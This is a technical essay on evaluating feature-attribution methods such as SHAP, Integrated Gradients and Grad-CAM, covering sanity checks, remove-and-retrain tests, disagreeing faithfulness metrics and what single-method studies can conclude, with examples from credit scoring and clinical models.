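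SHAP assigned 16% of its total attribution to noise features on the linear task, 41% on the nonlinear task and 50% on the interaction task. AGOP-IxG assigned them the lowest share on all three tasks, at 7%, 24% and 40%.

Some of that attribution may be correct. The networks on the nonlinear and interaction tasks had fitted their training data perfectly, including labels that Katakam had made wrong on purpose by adding noise. A network can only do this by memorising accidental patterns, and some of these may involve the noise features. If so, a faithful method should give those features some credit, because what the network learned may differ from the formula it was meant to learn.

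On the nonlinear and interaction tasks, the "correct" attribution was the formula's gradient multiplied by the input, which favours methods that calculate something similar. In the earlier example of *x*², this calculation gives 2 where SHAP correctly gives 1. For the same reason, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) rejects gradients as the right answer for methods that divide up the output. SHAP still beat Gradient × Input on these tasks, so this choice of "correct" answer can't explain SHAP's lead over that method.

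### Randomization checks

A much weaker requirement is that attributions should depend on the model at all. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this for image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the attribution maps before and after. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If the maps stay the same, they can't reveal what the network learned.

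The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed. Guided Backpropagation, which works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no model.

Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network. The maps before and after randomisation also remained similar in rank correlation when the researchers ignored signs, but with signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Because both methods give zero to any pixel that equals its baseline value, the recognisable shape comes from the picture, and the network mainly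 affects the signs and sizes of the attributions within it.

Adebayo and colleagues didn't test SHAP, but *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepSHAP's maps change when the weights are random. Passing this test shows little, because a method that used the network's weights to generate meaningless numbers would also pass.

Failing a sanity check isn't conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested Guided Backpropagation on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. The method highlighted that object, and its maps differed clearly from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph with one object, a trained network and an edge detector may respond to the same outline, so similar maps don't prove that the method ignores the model.

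### Removal with retraining

If an attribution method finds the features a model relies on, removing them should reduce the model's accuracy. The simplest test deletes the top-ranked pixels from images and measures how far accuracy falls. But accuracy also falls because the network was not trained on images with missing pixels.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this problem. A network that classified 76.7% of ordinary photographs correctly fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with an average colour. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.5%, so most of the useful information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

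The ROAR test (RemOve And Retrain) removes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from each training and test image, trains new networks from scratch, and compares their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. By this test, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than a random ranking, and often worse. Averaging each method's attributions over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Two variants, one that squares the noisy attributions before averaging and one that takes their variance, did far better than random.

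Hooker and colleagues didn't include SHAP, but *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied their test to DeepSHAP on small images. With both DeepSHAP and Integrated Gradients, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Removing Grad-CAM's top pixels reduced accuracy much more.

It is less clear what such scores show about the original model, because a new network may learn to use a feature that the old one ignored. If two features carry the same information, removing the one that the old network used does not hurt the new network's performance, because it can use the other.

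A method can also score well on this test just by putting its highest attributions next to each other. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of the pixels from photographs of birds in two patterns, neither of which was chosen using a model. Networks trained on images with scattered pixels missing were still right 71% of the time, because neighbouring pixels supply most of the lost information. With one solid rectangle missing, accuracy was only 28%.

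Song and colleagues showed this for real attribution maps by blurring them. Blurring a map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs, so this bias may account for part of its advantage over DeepSHAP. In the 2021 comparison, smoothing another method's maps raised that method's score to Grad-CAM's level.

Tables have no neighbouring pixels, so they avoid this bias. Katakam ran the test on two tabular datasets, one on income and one on credit-card defaults, and removed features according to each method's average ranking. The five methods nearly tied, with areas under the accuracy curve of 0.394 to 0.401 for income and 0.374 to 0.383 for defaults. Katakam concludes that all five find comparably important features. But he didn't include a random ranking, so the tie could also mean that the test doesn't separate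 good rankings from bad ones on these datasets. On the income data, removing the top 5–10% of features even raised accuracy slightly for four of the methods.

### Why faithfulness measures rank methods differently

Researchers have turned many of these ideas into numerical measures of faithfulness. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* shows that these measures don't agree on tabular data. For images, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that measures based on removing pixels step by step rank attribution methods much like measures that correlate attributions with the model's output. Measures designed to fix the flaws of these two groups give noticeably different rankings.

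Two common measures show how this can happen. *Sufficiency* measures whether the output stays roughly the same when only the features listed in an explanation are kept. *Comprehensiveness* measures whether the output falls when those features are removed. Suppose a risk score adds 4 points if an applicant has a short credit history, high card utilisation or both, and 3 points for past delinquency. An applicant with all three problems scores 7.

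| Reason named | Score if only this problem remains | Fall in score if only this problem goes away |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 0 |
| Past delinquency | 3 | 3 |

Credit history is the better explanation by sufficiency because it preserves more of the score, but delinquency is better by comprehensiveness because fixing the credit history alone changes nothing. Both measurements are correct. SHAP attributes 3 points to delinquency and 2 each to credit history and utilisation, so its top reason, delinquency, would be the better explanation by comprehensiveness but not by sufficiency.

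A third measure, *infidelity*, uses the attributions to predict how the output will respond to a set of input changes, then averages the squared errors. Which attribution method scores better depends on the changes. In the *x*² example, the gradient is more accurate for small steps, and SHAP is more accurate for a step all the way back to the baseline.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight measures in a common form and found that they differ in how they change the input, which response counts as a success and how they combine the results. In their view, requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't settle these choices, because a list of attributions can be read as different claims about the model, such as "these features were enough" or "without these features the output would have been lower".

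This explains much of the disagreement, but some measures are also easy to fool. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd attribution map that beats leading methods on existing measures. According to the survey, this happens because such measures rely on altered images, which may look nothing like the network's training data.

A measure can also favour a method by construction. Shanklin and colleagues build a measure for explanations of credit refusals on which the reasons picked by the Shapley-based method always score at least as high as any other list of the same length. It checks whether the risk score falls further when more of the listed factors return to their approved values, and it weights combinations of factors as KernelSHAP does. A lender could use it to report that its explanations are as faithful as possible without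 learning anything new about them.

Shanklin and colleagues recommend choosing the measure for a credit refusal notice to suit the notice's purpose. They favour comparing the applicant with someone who barely qualified, because the notice explains why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them. The legal rules don't settle how to treat joint effects. If the aim is to help applicants find errors in their files, resetting one feature at a time can work better than SHAP, as in the earlier example of the two refusal notices.

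## What a study that tests only SHAP can conclude

The number of attribution methods a study needs depends on its conclusion. Suppose a team applies only SHAP to a bank's credit model. The team could draw four kinds of conclusion, and each needs different support.

| The claim is about | Example | What else has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP's output | The top-ranked feature changes with the background data | The estimates have converged, and the paper names the version of SHAP, the background data and the output scale |
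| The model | The model relies mainly on credit history | The output responds to changes in credit history as the claim implies |
| Attribution methods in general | Attributions are unstable when features are correlated | The cause is something that other methods share with SHAP |
| People | Loan officers decide no better with explanations | Some officers saw no explanation, and the result doesn't depend on SHAP's particular values or plots |

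Writers can easily move from a claim in one row to a claim in another without new evidence, for example by restating "SHAP ranked credit history first" as "the model relies on credit history."

### Claims about the model

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, asked three small language models from 2024 to estimate the chance that a borrower would repay a loan. They also trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree model, on the same Lending Club records. SHAP was their only attribution method, and they used it to check the language models' statements about themselves.

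Gemma 2, one of the language models, answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, but its SHAP values for high ratios were positive. AlMarri and colleagues treat such mismatches as a sign that the model's own account may be wrong, which assumes that the SHAP values are right. Each SHAP explanation used only four random orders of the 21 features and five typical borrowers as background, so sampling error or the choice of background could also have caused the mismatch.

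The researchers could check this by raising the debt-to-income ratio in each of the 250 applications they explained, leaving everything else unchanged, and running the model again. This would take 250 runs per model, while the SHAP values took about 110,000.

A second attribution method wouldn't solve every problem. The lender's own grade for the loan (A to G) was the least important of ten listed features for LightGBM and the most important for all three language models. But the list also includes the sub-grade (A1 to G5), which contains the grade, so the models may rely on the lender's assessment to a similar extent and take it from different columns. Adding the two importance scores puts the lender's assessment first for every model. Another method might have shown the same difference between the columns, and a reader could still have mistaken it for a difference in how much the models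 rely on the lender's assessment.

*The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Anderson and Visweswaran, 2025) used SHAP to compare models before and after adding a constraint that reduces differences in error rates between Black and non-Black people. It found that the constraint could change the feature rankings considerably. However, retraining alone can reorder correlated features, so researchers would need to train several models without the constraint to see how much the rankings change anyway.

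Their statistical test also needs care, because it treats rankings as different if the correlation between them (ρ) isn't statistically significant. On their seven-feature dataset of childhood urinary infections, ρ has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, so a fairly similar ranking with a ρ of 0.7 would count as different. On their bleeding-risk dataset, which has 210 features, a ρ of 0.14 would be enough to count as consistent. The reported values of ρ are a better guide. One of the constrained neural networks detected only 1% of infections, compared with about half before it was constrained, so its new ranking describes a model that no hospital would use.

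Some SHAP studies do state limits of this kind. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), another audit of language models on financial data, warns that its attributions may depend on the background samples and the estimator, and suggests varying both. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* calls its SHAP rankings "hypothesis-generating and model-specific". Both caveats are sensible, but neither addresses whether another attribution method would give the same ranking.

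### Claims about people

A study of how explanations affect people needs a group that sees no explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. Ratings can't replace this comparison. In the bariatric study, five clinicians generally found the SHAP explanations understandable, but this doesn't show that the explanations would improve their decisions. *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay* states that it didn't examine how clinicians understand or use its SHAP output.

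Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) ran a much stronger test in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. They collected 3,735 reviews from 37 analysts, including fraud professionals, who judged whether cases were risky. The analysts saw either no explanation or one of eight versions of Shapley values, which differed in how they filled in absent features. The screen was otherwise the same. None of the versions improved accuracy, but explanations consistently made the analysts more confident.

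Because the result held for all eight versions, it probably doesn't depend on how SHAP fills in absent features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues go further and treat Shapley values as representative of feature attribution. Their experiment can't establish this, since LIME or a gradient-based method might have pointed the analysts to different features.

The rise in confidence may generalise more easily to other methods, because every version appeared as a bar chart with written reasons, and people might feel surer after seeing any plausible chart. A researcher could test this by showing the same chart with another method's values, or with the values shuffled among the features. If shuffled values raised confidence just as much, the display would explain the rise, and the finding would apply to any method that uses it.

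*Explanations are a Means to an End* also reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive text. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions, so the fraud result is no reason to think that explanations never help.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) tested whether maps from several attribution methods help people understand image classifiers. None of the methods helped people with one task, understanding the classifier's mistakes, even though the maps were about as faithful and as simple there as in the tasks where they did help. The suggested reason is that a map shows which region matters but not what about it matters, which is little use if the important regions look alike in both classes. If this is right, SHAP maps should have the same problem.

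Many studies of people can't support such comparisons. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* notes that they often examine one method without comparing it with others, and *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* lists several earlier studies of clinicians that tested only one type of explanation. Testing more methods reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two alternatives but lists LIME and Grad-CAM among the methods it left out.

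### When a finding carries over

In most of these cases, a finding about SHAP carries over to another method only if it depends on a property that both methods share, meaning that the finding would disappear without that property. This is easy to check for a theorem because the proof lists the properties it uses. Checking an experimental finding requires varying the suspected cause and seeing whether the result changes.

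| Finding | Property it rests on | Reaches | Does not reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions can't guarantee better than guessing about small changes | Completeness and linearity | Integrated Gradients | The plain gradient |
| KernelSHAP's values differ between runs | Random sampling | LIME | TreeSHAP |
| A feature the model doesn't use gets credit | Filling in values that are likely given the known features | Other methods that do the same | Marginal SHAP, Integrated Gradients |
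| Readers misunderstand a SHAP plot | The design of the plot | Other attributions in the same plot | SHAP values written out in a sentence |

A method's absence from the "Reaches" column doesn't show that the method is reliable. The plain gradient, for example, can also mislead about the effect of large changes to the input, but showing this requires separate evidence.

A finding about one version of SHAP may not apply even to another version. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that SHAP divides credit between a protected feature and its proxies, such as race and ZIP code, in ways that can mislead people about the source of discrimination. If the model never receives race as an input, conditional SHAP can still divide credit this way, but marginal SHAP cannot. If the model receives both race and ZIP code, how marginal SHAP divides the credit depends on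 how that model uses them.

Complaints about a plot may have little to do with the SHAP values it shows. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts assessed explanations against the requirements of EU data protection law. They found the SHAP plot's graphic design confusing, and one participant wanted more text. LIME's values would be just as confusing in the same plot. But some participants also wanted more information about the individual features, which a plain-text list of SHAP values wouldn't provide either.

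The rule can also show that a result has less to do with SHAP than it seems. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared ways of explaining a small decision model's output by removing words. When several words each gave the model enough evidence, removing one at a time changed the output by less than 0.01, and filler words rose in the ranking. KernelSHAP, another SHAP variant and LIME all handled this better. All three remove words in combinations, so their advantage seems to come from that rather than from Shapley values.

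Findings about gradient-based methods don't automatically apply to SHAP either. Sarpong and Commey tabulate which methods have passed or failed checks with randomised models or data. Their table has results for most of the common gradient-based methods but none for KernelSHAP or TreeSHAP.

Guided Backpropagation's failure in those checks seems to come from the way it alters the backward pass. KernelSHAP has no backward pass, so this failure isn't evidence about KernelSHAP. The outline that survived in the Integrated Gradients maps, however, came from pixels at their baseline value, which always get zero attribution. SHAP with a single baseline image also gives those pixels zero, so we should expect traces of the outline there too.

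### When SHAP alone is enough

A narrow claim may need only one method. If a paper reports how many samples KernelSHAP needs before its rankings settle, testing Integrated Gradients as well would add nothing. One method is also enough to disprove a general claim, so a single SHAP counterexample would refute the claim that attributions always rank a model's relevant features above its irrelevant ones. But SHAP alone is not enough when a paper's title or conclusion extends its findings to "attribution methods" in general.

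Studies of tree models can reasonably leave out Integrated Gradients, because gradients are useless there, but this doesn't justify leaving out every other check. LIME and permutation importance work on trees, and so does changing a feature and running the model again. Studies of neural networks can't use this defence, because those models have usable gradients.

Another defence of testing only SHAP is that it is what practitioners see. This works well if the question is whether a tool already in use helps the people who use it. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues based their screen on professional risk tools, so their result is relevant to fraud teams with similar screens even if it applies to no other method. A study that makes this defence should use the same version of SHAP and the same plots as practitioners, and it can't conclude that a different explanation would fail.

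Researchers can also use SHAP to find possible problems that they then test. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) audits a model that predicts from clinical notes whether a patient will soon leave hospital. The notes may already mention the plan to send the patient home, and such a model can use those mentions as a shortcut. The audit trains a first model, uses SHAP to find the words that contribute most to its predictions, masks those that also match a list of discharge terms, and trains a new model. In the note "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", it masks "tomorrow".

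This procedure doesn't require SHAP's values to be exactly right. If SHAP flags a harmless word, the new model loses a little information. Missing a word is more serious because the leak remains. The auditors can therefore show that they removed certain cues, but not that they removed all of them. A second attribution method would be useful even if it disagreed with SHAP, since the auditors could review every word that either method flags.

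### How to compare SHAP with another method

A comparison of attribution methods should start with the same output, features and baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed took care to match all three when they explained small classifiers (probes) that read GPT-2's internal components. They applied SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × (input − baseline) to the same score, before its conversion to a probability, and used the same components as features. Using the same features matters because, as Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) put it in their title, *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*.

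The baseline was harder to match. SHAP used 100 background rows, and the two gradient-based methods used the average of those rows. The average was used instead of zero because about 87% of the component values are zero, and with a zero baseline, Gradient × (input − baseline) would have given no credit to any inactive component. The difference in baselines may still explain part of the gap between SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Running Integrated Gradients from each of the 100 rows would have removed that difference.

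Running the methods on a case where they must agree is also a useful check on the code, since a ρ below 1 would reveal a mistake. All three gave identical rankings on the linear probe, as they should if the code is correct.

The methods should also differ in only one known respect. Sarpong and Commey object to comparing methods that make different choices, but methods that share every choice give the same answer, so their objection, taken literally, leaves very little to compare. If Gradient × (input − baseline) and Integrated Gradients disagree when everything else is the same, the slope must change between the baseline and the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are also a suitable pair when they use the same single baseline, because they then differ only in their paths.

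Before interpreting a disagreement between methods, researchers need to know how much each method's own results vary. Sarpong and Commey recommend comparing each estimate with one that uses many more samples or steps. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, found Integrated Gradients more stable than KernelSHAP on a sentiment classifier. But KernelSHAP's results changed with the input format and the background data, so the difference may reflect its settings more than the method itself. Kancharla also judged faithfulness partly by whether the highlighted words seemed plausible, but plausible words aren't necessarily the ones the model relied on.

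The comparison then needs a direct intervention on the model that the attributions explain. The change should be small for a claim about sensitivity, or a reset to the baseline value for a claim about the whole gap. The intervention also needs a control. When Xie and Al-Moubayed altered GPT-2's components, they measured effects against a run in which they had converted its internal numbers into components and back without any edit, so that conversion errors would not be mistaken for effects of the edit.

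The number of trained models a study needs depends on its claim. A lender explaining a refusal has to explain only the model it used, but a claim about what credit models learn from certain data requires testing several. Caraker and colleagues calculate that when a suspected proxy for a protected feature is strongly correlated with a legitimate feature, an audit of a single model has close to a 50% chance of flagging the proxy.

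*Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* (Zhang, Xu and Smith, 2026) advises medical researchers to repeat SHAP over 1,000 resampled datasets or several random seeds, and to add other methods such as LIME. But if the model stays fixed, repeating SHAP measures only how much the explanations vary. Retraining the model on each resampled dataset would also show how much its use of the features varies.

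Finally, the study should report how much agreement varies across predictions and how uncertain the average is. An average ρ of 0.6 could mean that the methods agree moderately on every prediction, or that ρ is 1 for half of the predictions and 0.2 for the other half. A thousand predictions from each of three models also aren't 3,000 independent tests, because predictions from the same model share its peculiarities, so the margin of error has to reflect that there are only three models.

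Cedro and Chlebus's comparison has several of these features. They asked whether larger image networks produce attributions that match regions marked in the images, such as infected areas of a lung. They tested 11 networks, with 7 million to 303 million parameters, on three datasets, and trained each network with three random seeds. They used five attribution methods: the gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Grad-CAM and permutation importance.

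Larger networks did no better in most comparisons, regardless of the attribution method. This makes the conclusion much safer than it would have been with GradientSHAP alone, although four of the five methods use gradients, so their results are not fully independent. An explanation also scores well only if it highlights the marked region, which is the wrong test if the network relies on something elsewhere in the image.

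Even *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025), which tested both gradient-based and perturbation-based methods on text, warns against assuming that its results apply to methods it did not test.

### Why averages and votes don't settle disagreements

When several methods disagree, the majority can be wrong. In the earlier example of savings and debt, KernelSHAP gave the exact Shapley values, while DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients gave a different answer, identical across the three. An analyst who wants Shapley values and follows the majority will therefore get the wrong answer. All three methods miss the case of debt without savings, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

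Averaging SHAP values with gradients can produce a number with no clear meaning, because a SHAP value is an amount of output and a gradient is an amount of output per unit of the feature. In the earlier linear model with weights of 1 and 10, the SHAP values were 20 and 10 and the gradients were 1 and 10, so the averages are 10.5 and 10. If someone measures the first feature in units 20 times as large, its average rises to 20, although the model and the applicant haven't changed.

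Averaging does make sense for repeated estimates of the same quantity, such as several KernelSHAP runs on one prediction.

Agreement between methods can still rule out some mistakes. If TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP give the same ranking with the same background data and output scale, the ranking probably isn't an artifact of KernelSHAP's random sampling. But their agreement wouldn't show that the background data were suitable.

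### The 2026 reporting checklist

Readers can't apply the shared-property rule if a paper leaves out the properties. Sarpong and Commey propose a list of ten things a study using attributions should report, and illustrate it with TreeSHAP on a credit model.

| What to report | Their example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted trees, probability of default |
| Features and how the study displays them | The 14 columns of the credit dataset |
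| Baseline | 1,000 training records |
| Treatment of absent features | Marginal |
| Path or sampling method | Exact TreeSHAP |
| Mathematical properties | Completeness, symmetry, consistency and others |
| Approximation and randomness | None, because the calculation is exact |
| Randomisation check | Attributions change when the weights are random |
| Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
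| Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

The list is practical, since most of its entries would fit in one paragraph of a paper. It would also let readers tell whether a study used marginal or conditional SHAP, which papers often leave unclear.

The example shows that filling in the checklist isn't enough. The calculation is exact for those 1,000 records, but a different 1,000 would give slightly different attributions. It isn't clear what "random weights" means for a tree ensemble, which has splits and leaf values. The checklist requires at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, but the example gives only infidelity, which measures faithfulness. The infidelity of 0.012 is also hard to judge without the score of another set of attributions on the same model.

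None of the ten items requires a second attribution method, which is reasonable because a narrow claim about SHAP may not need one. A more important gap is that none requires researchers to check whether the result holds when they retrain the model. They could complete the whole list for one credit model and report income as the main reason for refusals, even if SHAP would have ranked debt first after another training run.
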